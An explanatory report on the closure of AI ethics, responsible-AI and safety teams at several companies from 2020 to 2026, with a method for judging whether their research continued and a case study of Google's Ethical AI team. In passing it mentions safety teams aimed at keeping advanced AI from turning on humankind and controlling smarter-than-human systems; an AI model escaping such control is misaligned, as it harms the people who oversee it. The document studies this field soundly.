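# What became of the research when AI companies closed their ethics, responsible-AI and safety teams

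## The teams that were closed and the question of their research

Between 2020 and 2026, several large technology companies broke up teams that studied the harms and risks of the companies' own artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each closed at least one such team, and Google removed the two leaders of another. Some teams mainly advised colleagues building products, others published research, and several did both. Does the research stop when a company closes such a team?

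Research does not have to end when a company closes the team doing it. Colleagues in other departments may take it over, or former members may continue it at a university, a non-profit or another company. But company staff can often study things that outsiders cannot. In 2022 Microsoft's ethics and society team examined Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written prompts, before its launch. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team warned in a memo that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. Outsiders could run that test only after the tool was released, too late to influence the launch.

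### Ethics, responsible-AI and long-term safety teams

Companies and journalists use the terms "ethics", "responsible AI" and "safety" loosely, but the work differs. An ethics team studies how systems that are in use, or soon will be, affect people. It might ask whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, or whether a news feed favours one political side. Fortune (2021) reported that Google's Ethical AI team did this kind of work within Google Brain, an AI research division. At Twitter, the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team did it. The team was known as META but had no relation to the company Meta. VentureBeat wrote that it worked to make Twitter's algorithms more transparent and fair.

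Responsible-AI teams deal with many of the same harms, but their job is closer to quality control. They turn a company's principles into rules, tests and tools that engineers can apply. Meta's Responsible AI team was primarily responsible for preventing harm from the AI that Meta developed and deployed, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). At Microsoft, ethics and responsible AI overlapped. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the ethics and society team, a mix of engineers, designers and philosophers, showed product staff how to apply them. One of the team's tools was a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause.

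Long-term safety teams study the risks of AI systems more capable than today's, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can work autonomously and automate a wide range of human tasks. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) describes the job of OpenAI's Superalignment team as making sure that such a system would not turn on humankind. The company's AGI Readiness team worked on safeguards for advanced systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness*. Its Preparedness team only partly fits this description because it assessed whether OpenAI's existing models posed catastrophic risks, including biological and cyber risks.

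OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is even harder to classify. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, which sounds more like internal communication than research. But Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a team working to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values."

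Teams also differ in which division they belong to. A product-embedded team, such as Microsoft's ethics and society team, is part of a product division and advises on the products the company releases. A research-lab group, such as Google's Ethical AI team, is part of a research division, and its managers judge it mainly by its research output.

### The closures

Twitter's closure of its META team was the most abrupt. Elon Musk ended his first week as owner by dismissing almost half the workforce, and The Quint quoted him as saying that the company was losing over $4 million a day. He gave this as the reason for some 3,700 job cuts, without explaining the cuts to META in particular. The first evidence of what had happened to the team came from its own members. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen of them, including the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury. VentureBeat reported that Twitter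 dismissed the entire team, while Business Insider, citing *Wired*, reported that one member remained.

The other companies mostly gave the gentler reason that responsibility work belongs throughout the company. In *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had spent years building such work into its engineering processes. OpenAI said it would integrate Superalignment's work more deeply with its research teams. Critics respond, according to Axios, that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and a say in decisions.

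At Microsoft, haste also played a part. In October 2022 John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the ethics and society team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", according to a recording of the meeting obtained by Platformer. Montgomery also said that the team was not going away but "evolving". Microsoft eliminated the team about five months later. A company may sincerely want to spread the work around and also want fewer people slowing its launches, so the reasons companies gave, listed in the table below, may not be their only ones.

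Google is a special case because it kept its team. Timnit Gebru, one of the two co-leaders, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper critical of the company's technology. Gebru says Google fired her by email, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). A day earlier, Google had put the team and other fairness groups under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, according to Fortune (2021). The case is in the table because a research group that loses both its leaders within three months may well lose its research too.

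OpenAI disputes the most recent reported closure, that of its Preparedness team. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that it had not, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that the team's head had left that post. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, so the dispute is partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. The dispute came soon after a larger reorganisation, in which OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, *OpenAI folds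 safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026).

Firm headcounts are scarce, and the table marks missing sizes and reasons as unconfirmed.

| Team | Task | Peak size | Date and manner of closing | Company's stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | Research on bias and other harms of AI | Unconfirmed | Not closed; leaders removed December 2020 and February 2021 | Gebru resigned (she denies this); Mitchell broke conduct and security rules | Fortune; Axios |
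| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Ethics research and engineering | About two dozen | September 2022; most members moved to product teams | Unconfirmed | Bove |
| Twitter, META | Fairer and more transparent algorithms | Unconfirmed | 4 November 2022; layoffs | Company-wide losses | VentureBeat; The Quint |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Applying AI principles to product design | About 30, in 2020 | Cut to about seven in October 2022; eliminated 6 March 2023 | Responsibility work should sit with product teams | Platformer; Bove |
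| Amazon, ethical AI unit at Twitch | AI ethics for a live-streaming service | Unconfirmed | March 2023; layoffs | Unconfirmed | Bove |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Preventing harm from Meta's AI | Unconfirmed | November 2023; most members moved to the generative AI team, the rest to AI infrastructure | The change would help the work "scale" | Verdict |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Unconfirmed | May 2024; both leaders left, research teams absorbed the work | Deeper integration with research | Axios |
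| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Safeguards for advanced AI | Unconfirmed | October 2024; members reassigned | Unconfirmed | The Decoder |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Seven at closing | Early 2026; members reassigned | Unconfirmed | Platformer |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks | Unconfirmed | Reportedly end of July 2026; work split by subject | "Streamlining", in press reports; OpenAI denies any closure | Constantin; Engadget |

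Two further cases from 2026 are not confirmed closures. At xAI, Musk's AI company, a former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reports that another source called safety "a dead org" and that Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. His reply reads more like a defence of having no separate team than a denial. The claim that xAI had a working safety team and dissolved it rests on unnamed sources.

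In the other case, Google transferred a 90-person AI responsibility team from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, to global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, and critics feared that the team would lose access and independence. Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google had moved the Responsible AI teams of its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*.

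### Closing a team, ending a function, ending research

Press reports of these events tend to conflate closing a team, ending a function and ending research, which can happen separately. Closing a team changes the company's organisation chart. Ending a function means the company stops doing a recurring task, such as checking a model for dangers before release. Research ends only when nobody pursues the team's questions any more.

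A company can easily close a team and keep doing its work. Google (2026) says experts review its AI products before launch, and a company can assign such reviews to almost any department. Google's description of its own reviews doesn't establish how strict they are. OpenAI's Preparedness team may be another example. Even by the *Financial Times* account, OpenAI kept named people in charge of biological and cyber risk, though in Constantin's view it lost a single team that could see the whole picture.

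Research can also suffer when a team survives, because a company can add researchers and still hold back their papers. In May 2021, three months after Mitchell's dismissal, Google announced that it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 (Tech Brew, 2021). That figure covered Croak's whole division, which included Ethical AI. A year later Alex Hanna, a former member of the team, told Tech Brew (2022) that Croak had encouraged staff to continue their research, but that they also faced "a really arduous publication-approval process".

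The fate of the research is hardest to judge when a team's members are reassigned. A closed team is *dispersed* when the company moves its members to other teams, as Meta did with Responsible AI. Meta said that the members would go on supporting responsible AI work across the company. That support could well continue while the research stops, since someone who joins a product group may keep checking products for harm but have no time for the studies the old team had planned. Reassigned people also don't always stay. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" when the team closed, but by that summer Achiam was leaving the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

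Layoffs do not always show up immediately as a fall in published work. Twitter's META team expected Musk to shut it down, so it hurried to publish its findings. Three weeks before the takeover it posted a paper on bias in content moderation without waiting for peer review, and several more papers followed quickly, Business Insider reported. A count of papers alone would therefore show the team's output peaking just before it was closed.

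### Lines of work and what can become of them

Most teams study several questions, and research on some may continue after a team closes while research on others stops. It therefore makes more sense to follow each *line of work* than each team. A line of work is a question that people pursue through several outputs with a shared method, dataset or kind of access. For example, Chowdhury's team at Twitter ran a contest that invited outsiders to find bias in an algorithm. That contest was a single output, but a series of contests with a common method would be a line of work. A team's *research agenda* is the set of lines of work that it pursued or had publicly planned.

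What became of a closed team's research depends heavily on *internal access*, meaning data, models, computing power or live experiments that only a company's staff can use. When Jan Leike, one of Superalignment's leaders, left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that the company had not put enough computing power into research on controlling AI smarter than people.

Suppose a team at a social-media company regularly runs experiments on live users to learn whether the feed favours one political party, and the company then closes the team. One of five things can happen to this research.

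- It has *continued in house* if other staff of the same company carry it on: the company's data scientists, say, keep running the experiments.
- It has *moved outside* if people or bodies elsewhere carry it on with comparable means, as when the company lets a university group run the same experiments on its users.
- It has *moved with loss of access* if outsiders pursue the same question without the data, models or experiments the team had, for instance by recruiting volunteers who record what their own feeds show them.
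- It has *ceased* if a long enough search, after a long enough wait, finds nobody pursuing it: years pass, and neither the company nor anyone else measures the feed's political slant.
- It is *undetermined* if public evidence cannot settle which of the other four holds, as when the company says that the experiments go on but publishes nothing about them.

Access to a company's data can also shrink after a team is closed. Until Musk's takeover, academics relied heavily on Twitter's API, which outside programs use to collect the platform's data. By May 2023, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023), Musk's attempts to make money from the service had left them struggling to replace the API. A member of Twitter's META team who went to a university to keep studying the platform would have lost access to the company's internal data in November 2022 and,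 within a few months, to much of the data available to outsiders.

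## How to test whether a closed team's research ended

To choose among these five verdicts, an investigator has to establish what the team was working on, when it closed, where its members went and what anyone has published on the same questions since. This involves searching web pages and author lists, as well as some counting, and the result of a count can depend heavily on the method.

### Lines of work and the closing date

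The investigator starts by listing the team's lines of work. Without a list, almost any closed team's research seems to have continued, because somebody will always be publishing on "fairness" or "safety". Papers are the main source, but they describe work the team finished months earlier. Blog posts, talks and published plans show what the team planned to do next.

How broadly to define each line of research is a matter of judgement. "Bias in AI" is so broad that work on it will never cease. A line tied to a single dataset is too narrow, since researchers who switch to a better dataset are still pursuing the same question. One reasonable test is whether a former team member would recognise a later paper as the next step in the same project. It is best to finish the list before searching for later papers, so that the results don't influence how the lines are defined.

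A team's closing date can be unclear. Microsoft's ethics and society team had shrunk to about seven people five months before it closed, so any research that needed a larger team probably stopped then. When two dates are plausible, the investigator can run the test with both and distrust a result that holds for only one.

### Following the authors

The next step is to find out where each author of the team's papers went. Personal websites, professional profiles and the author lines of later papers usually show this. If four of six members joined the same university, later papers on the team's questions will probably come from there, so that is a good place to search.

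The investigator then needs a rule for deciding which papers count as a company's. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, counted a paper if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work, so this rule excludes papers to which company staff contributed little. Counting every paper with at least one author at the company catches more collaborations, but it can also attribute a university's project to the company because of a single minor contributor.

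Counting every paper with a company author, instead of only the papers the company led, can more than double the total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers and had at least one author on 107. After a team closes, papers led by company staff are evidence that its line of work has continued in house. If company staff appear only as co-authors, the work has more likely moved elsewhere, with some help from the company.

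Matching papers to companies is also difficult. Some of the earlier studies that Färber and Tampakis (2023) review in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* identified companies by matching strings of text. Databases that give each organisation a fixed identifier are more reliable, but researchers must still decide which units to count as part of an organisation. Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) treated Google and DeepMind as one organisation throughout. A 2022 paper by Google's Ethical AI team, which belonged to Google Brain, could therefore count in the second study but not the first.

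Papers can also be counted whole or fractionally. Whole counting credits one paper to every institution with an author on it. Fractional counting divides the paper among the institutions: if two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Strauss and colleagues give both figures for research on AI safety and reliability. In their sample, universities had 2.1 times as many papers as companies by whole counting (795 to 383) and 1.7 times as many by fractional counting (438 to 255).

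The main question about a closed team is whether papers on its topic still appear at all, and whole counting is the more direct way to check. Fractional counting is better for comparing how much institutions contribute, although it gives every co-author equal weight, even those who did little.

### Counting later papers by topic

Searching by keyword is the easiest way to find later papers on a topic, and anyone can repeat the search. But it misses papers with unusual titles. The keywords that Delaney and colleagues used did not pick up "Melting Pot 2.0", a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. In *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an online discussion of their study, a reader estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models. A co-author replied that most of the missing papers had no listed keyword in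 the title and no link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would have treated the three companies inconsistently. That is a good reason to leave them out when comparing companies, but someone tracing a single closed team should add every paper they can find.

Keyword searches also return irrelevant papers. Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?* that "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images, and "bias" can be statistical or social. Silva therefore gave a language model written definitions of AI ethics and AI safety and used it to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. A second model, run on samples, matched its decisions about which papers to keep for closer study 98% of the time.

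The models agreed less reliably on whether ethics or safety was central to a paper. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but most papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. Silva's team also had a human reader check 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and the reader agreed with the main model on 96.

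The third option is to read the papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), one of the two authors sorted 3,555 papers by hand, reading titles and abstracts in random order and giving each paper up to three categories. This is slow and relies on one person's judgement, but a closed team rarely leaves more than a few hundred candidate papers. For a set that small, the best approach is probably to search widely by keyword and author name, then read the results.

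The search also has to go beyond conference proceedings, because much safety research never goes through peer review. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints, which are papers that researchers post online themselves, from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, scanned the companies' main research pages and found that the share of Anthropic's posts that were about safety had fallen markedly. A reader then pointed out that the scan had left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts.

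### How long a silence has to last

If the search finds no new papers, the significance of that gap depends on how often the team used to publish. A year without a paper probably means the team has stopped if it used to publish monthly, but a team that published every two years may be between papers.

The Poisson distribution is the standard model for events that happen at random moments. Under this model, if a team publishes an average of λ papers a year and nothing has changed, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. By convention, a gap in publication is evidence of a change at the 5% level if it would occur by chance no more than one time in twenty. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, or about 3, so the gap has to last about 3/λ years.

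That is four and a half months for a line of work with eight papers a year, 18 months for one with two papers a year, and nine years for one with a paper every three years. Many small lines of work will therefore stay undetermined for a long time.

The count of months starts only after the publication lag, because papers from before the closure can still appear until then. If the lag is a year, testing a line of research that produced two papers a year takes two and a half years from the closure.

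The rule assumes that the old rate was steady and that the investigator knows it, but investigators usually estimate it from a handful of papers. Say a team published six papers in the three years before it closed and none in the t years since. If the closure changed nothing, each paper was equally likely to appear at any point in those 3 + t years, so the chance that all six appeared in the first three is (3/(3 + t))^6. This drops to 5% when t is about 1.94, so the wait is 23 months rather than 18.

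The rule also assumes that papers appear independently, but they often don't, because conference deadlines bunch them together and one project can yield several. Eight papers a year from two projects are closer to two independent papers than to eight. A team that sends everything to one annual conference will publish nothing for most of every year.

The search for papers has to be as thorough after the closure as before it. If the investigator calculates the team's earlier publication rate from its complete publication list, but then uses a keyword search that misses half the papers, they have to wait twice as long before concluding that the research ended.

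Checking many lines of work at once makes a false positive more likely. If a team had ten lines and all of them continued unchanged, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one fell silent long enough for the test to count it as ended. One silent line out of ten is therefore weak evidence by itself that any of the research ended.

The same model can detect a partial decline in publications. If eight papers a year were normal, the chance of three or fewer in a full year would be about 4%. Such a result suggests that the work has shrunk, though somebody is still doing it.

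Even a long silence shows only that nobody is publishing. The chance that the research has ended also depends on how likely it was to continue unpublished, so a long silence does not by itself make that chance 95%.

### Datasets, successors and the verdict

Some teams leave behind datasets, software or documentation, which need separate checks. The useful evidence is the date of the last substantial change, who made it and whether anyone answers users' questions. A file can stay online for years after people stop maintaining it. A lack of updates is stronger evidence that work has ended for software that has to keep working with newer programs than for a finished dataset, which may need no changes.

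The investigator then looks for a named successor, meaning a person or organisation that has publicly taken on the work. A clear example is OpenAlex, which set out to maintain and improve the data from Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue of research papers that has ended. Färber and Tampakis used Microsoft Academic Graph for their publication count, and Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex for theirs.

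A company's promise that "the work continues" is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger if the company names the person responsible, and stronger still if that person publishes something. Departing researchers' announcements that they will continue the work elsewhere need the same caution, since a new employer may give them other work.

The investigator then classifies each line of research by who is doing the work and with what resources. If outsiders are doing it, the investigator has to compare their data, models and experiments with the team's to tell "moved outside" from "moved with loss of access". "Ceased" requires a wide search, a long enough period without publications and no sign of unpublished work. If any of these conditions isn't met, the line is undetermined.

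This example, including the figures in the table, is invented to show the steps together. A company closes a six-person team on 1 January 2023. The team's papers usually appear within a year of the research, so the investigator ignores the seven that come out in 2023 and measures any gap in publication from 1 January 2024. The investigator runs the search on 1 January 2026.

| Line of work | Papers a year before closure | Silence needed after the lag | Situation in January 2026 | Verdict |
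|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political slant of the feed, tested on live users | 2 | 18 months | No papers; two former members remain at the company, which says the tests continue | Undetermined |
| Photo-labelling errors on dark skin, studied with users' photos | 8 | 4.5 months | Eleven papers by former members at a university, using public photos | Moved with loss of access |
| Software for documenting datasets | None | Does not apply | Two new versions by company engineers | Continued in house |
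| Effects of warning labels on posts | 4 | 9 months | No papers; all authors work on other subjects, and the company has dropped the labels | Ceased |

Both the feed experiments and the warning-label research have gone long enough without a publication to suggest that they ended, but the case is stronger for the labels. The labels are gone, so company staff have little left to study. The feed experiments may be continuing unpublished, because the feed still exists, people who know how to run the tests still work there, and the company has a reason to keep the results private.

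The timing of the search also matters. If the investigator had searched a year earlier, the feed would have gone only 12 months after the lag without a new paper. A line of research still producing two papers a year has about a 14% chance of a gap that long.

### Misleading signals

Papers can appear long after a team has closed, which makes finished work look current. One paper from Twitter's internal research came out in 2024, more than a year after the company dismissed its META team. Conversely, a team that expects to close may hurry its papers out, as META did. Including the months of that rush inflates λ and makes the necessary silence look too short, so it is safer to leave them out of the calculation.

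Affiliations can mislead for similar reasons. Authors often list their employer at the time they did the research or submitted the paper. If they leave before publication, the paper still bears the old company's name, and anyone counting papers by affiliation will credit the company with research that nobody there does any more. Checking the submission date and the authors' current web pages usually clears this up.

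Research can also continue under another name. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a variant of it, while mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. The company's labels are a poor guide too. Only seven of the 52 research articles it had tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics". OpenAI also changed its tags over time. For example, a 2023 article first appeared under "Safety & Alignment" and later only under "Safety".

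A search for "ethics" on such a website would therefore find little at any date, whatever the staff were studying. It is safer to search for details that don't change with the label, such as the method, the dataset and the authors' names. The research can also change while the words used to describe it stay the same, which is another reason to read the papers.

Unpublished research is the hardest to account for. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. Results that make a system safer may also make it more capable and so help competitors, and details of a defence may help attackers. Sometimes staff just don't want the work of writing a paper. Research on making models resist attack is especially likely to stay private, so a lack of papers on that subject is weaker evidence that the research ended than a lack of papers on, say, the inner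 workings of models.

Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation or make its product more useful. By the same reasoning, a closed team's research is more likely to have continued quietly if it makes the product better than if it only exposes the product's faults. But this is a guess about motives, and isn't enough to change a finding from "undetermined" to "continued in house".

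Finally, researchers may drop a method because its results disappoint them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, moved away from its mathematical research on the foundations of agency after becoming pessimistic about getting results in time. Some users of sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside a model, also found the results disappointing. If a company closes a team while researchers are losing confidence in such a method, the work has ended, but the closure may not be the reason. A reader can check whether researchers who never worked for the company also dropped the method.

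### What published counts can show

Several studies have counted research on AI safety and ethics, but their figures may not show what happened to the closed teams' work. The study by Delaney and colleagues is the most relevant because it looks only at companies, and it covers January 2022 to July 2024. The original version left out some relevant papers because of errors in the code. The corrected version, from September 2024, includes 80 papers.

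Of these papers, 31 dealt with better ways of using human feedback to train models and 19 with how models work internally. Ten concerned robustness, or how well a system copes with unusual inputs, and nine concerned tests for dangerous properties. None dealt mainly with the risks of interactions between several AI systems, but DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and its staff had published relevant work that fell outside the search rules. A count of zero in this study therefore doesn't show that a company had stopped a line of research or had never started it.

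The study's data also stop too early, only two months after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. Most papers from those two months would reflect research done while the team still existed. The study is useful as a record of what the three companies published before that closure, and it can supply a starting publication rate for some lines of work.

Strauss and colleagues cover five companies and six American universities over a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI and used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 1,178 on safety and reliability. They then used a language model to sort those papers into eight categories. The companies concentrated on testing models and making them behave as intended. Strauss and colleagues conclude that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics.

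The study shows that company research on ethics was scarce in generative AI, but it can't show whether the work of a particular team at Microsoft or Meta continued. To enter the sample, a paper had to use a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in its title or abstract. Much of the ethics teams' work concerned other technology, such as face recognition or the ranking of posts, and would usually be excluded. The chart of paper numbers also omits figures below ten, so a small amount of company research on ethics would not show.

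The data also have gaps. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta, and say they probably underestimate the companies' influence as a result. One OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations also seems to be missing.

They also report that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and suggest that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons. But the figures also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities, while the number of papers accepted at the ten conferences in Silva's study rose by 35% over the same period. Some of the apparent fall may therefore be due to the gaps in the database. Anyone who finds a drop in a company's output after a closure should check whether similar institutions show the same drop.

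Newer counts are larger and describe the whole field.

| Study | Papers on safety or ethics | Period | Where they come from | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 | January 2022 to July 2024 | Websites of three companies; preprints | By hand, with a language model as a check |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | January 2020 to March 2025 | OpenAlex; two companies' websites | Keywords, then a language model |
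| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 | 2019 to 2026 | Three machine-learning conferences | Language model |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 | Up to July 2025 | Two ethics conferences; safety papers and preprints | By hand |
| Silva | 6,408 | 2020 to 2025 | Ten conferences | Language model, with human checks |

According to Silva, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, although their number rose from 318 to 1,213. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports almost the same shares for safety in 2023, 2024 and 2025. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the two studies cover three of the same conferences and used language models from the same developer.

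This growth in papers makes it easier to mistake new work on a closed team's general subject for a continuation of the team's research. A search for the subject will nearly always find something, even if nobody has taken up the team's own questions. The growth also means that many more people outside the companies could take up those questions. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the conference count had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026.

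However, few of the newcomers study products in use. In Silva's count, 4.8% of ethics papers and 0.8% of safety papers include evidence from deployed systems. Other researchers are therefore less likely to have continued a closed team's experiments on its own company's live products than its studies of publicly available models.

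## Google's Ethical AI team after 2020 and the institutes its members joined

Google kept its Ethical AI team, so there is no closing date from which to count later papers. The evidence has to come from the people who left, including both leaders and at least two other members, and from what those who stayed could still do.

### The team's research before December 2020

The team's best-known invention is the model card, a short document that developers publish with an AI model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Eight of the nine authors, including Gebru, had Google addresses.

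*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists nine sections in a model card. The first gives basic facts such as the model's version, release date, licence and a contact, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The next three cover the model's intended use, the groups of people or conditions that might affect its performance, and how the developer measured that performance. The fifth and sixth describe the test data and the training data. The last three contain the test results, ethical considerations (such as whether the model uses sensitive data) and any other caveats.

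The results matter most for research on bias, because the developer reports them separately for each group and for combinations of groups. Suppose a program that detects smiles makes mistakes on 2% of young men, 8% of older men, 8% of young women and 2% of older women, and that the four groups are equally large. The error rate is then 5% for men, women, the young and the old, and the higher rate for older men and young women appears only in the combined figures. These numbers are invented, but Mitchell and colleagues did publish two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

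The team also studied datasets. In 2018, Gebru and others had proposed "datasheets", which describe a dataset much as a model card describes a model. According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, the team examined how social ideas of race show up in AI systems and released a framework for finding risks in models still under development.

The fifth line of work, criticism of large language models, led to Gebru's exit. These models learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, and Google was building some of the largest. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues recommended that developers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before building a large model. They also recommended selecting and documenting training data carefully instead of taking in everything on the web, and pursuing research directions other than ever larger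 models.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Google reviews its researchers' papers before they can publish them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that reviewers had found that a paper Gebru co-wrote "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored too much relevant research, Fortune (2020) reported. Executives demanded that Gebru retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, according to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021).

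Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, and would otherwise agree on a last day after her holiday, according to her posts quoted in Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?*. Google answered that it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, citing an email she had sent to colleagues, which it called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". In that email, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru told them that writing more documents would tire them out and nobody would listen. She suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

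Google chose the date of Gebru's departure, whether it was a resignation or a dismissal. The cause is less clear. Dean cited the quality of the paper and Gebru's conditions. DAIR, the institute she later founded, says that Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination at work. In a social media profile, Gebru gives both that and her writing on language models as reasons. The cause matters for the research because a dispute over the paper would have made language models a risky subject for her colleagues, whereas they could have kept studying them if the dispute was mainly about how Google treated its staff.

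More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Mitchell, the team's other leader, publicly blamed racism and sexism at the company, and used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her account. It said that thousands of files had been taken through it and shared with several outside accounts, and five weeks later it fired her for breaking its conduct and security rules. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, wrote that the Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, was concerned that Google was retaliating against her for supporting Gebru. Both explanations could be true, since a search for evidence of discrimination might also break security rules.

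Dean later apologised to staff, saying that Google should have handled Gebru's exit with more sensitivity.

### Criticism of language models outside Google

The disputed paper appeared in March 2021 at the conference it was written for. Its listed authors were Emily Bender of the University of Washington, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), listed Mitchell under her real name and added three collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Tracing this line of work through the published author list would therefore miss three of the seven people behind it.

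This line of research moved outside Google easily because it was already partly outside. The paper's first author, Bender, worked at a university, and the paper was a critical review that needed no experiments on Google's models. Bender and Gebru have continued this work. DAIR now lists Bender among its people, and she wrote a book, *The AI Con*, with Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team. Gebru won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype of AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused AI companies of marketing unreliable systems as all-knowing.

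Much of this work is commentary for the public, which takes fewer resources and less inside access than new measurements. An outside critic can argue that developers should consider a model's energy use, but has to estimate that figure, while the company's engineers can look it up.

### The Distributed AI Research Institute

Gebru founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google. Hanna joined in February 2022 and became its director of research. Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, joined at the same time. Nyalleng Moorosi, also at DAIR, had been one of the first employees of Google's research laboratory in Africa. The rest of DAIR's people came from outside Google and include a former Amazon delivery driver, a radio journalist and an organiser of gig workers. Several are part-time fellows or students.

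The institute started with $3.7 million, mostly from large American foundations, and planned to earn more of its income from consulting, according to Tech Brew (2021). Foundations still pay for much of its work. The Ford Foundation granted it $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026 (*General Support*), and the MacArthur Foundation granted it $800,000 over 22 months, starting in 2025 (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*). While both ran, the two grants came to about $1.15 million a year, enough for only a small staff.

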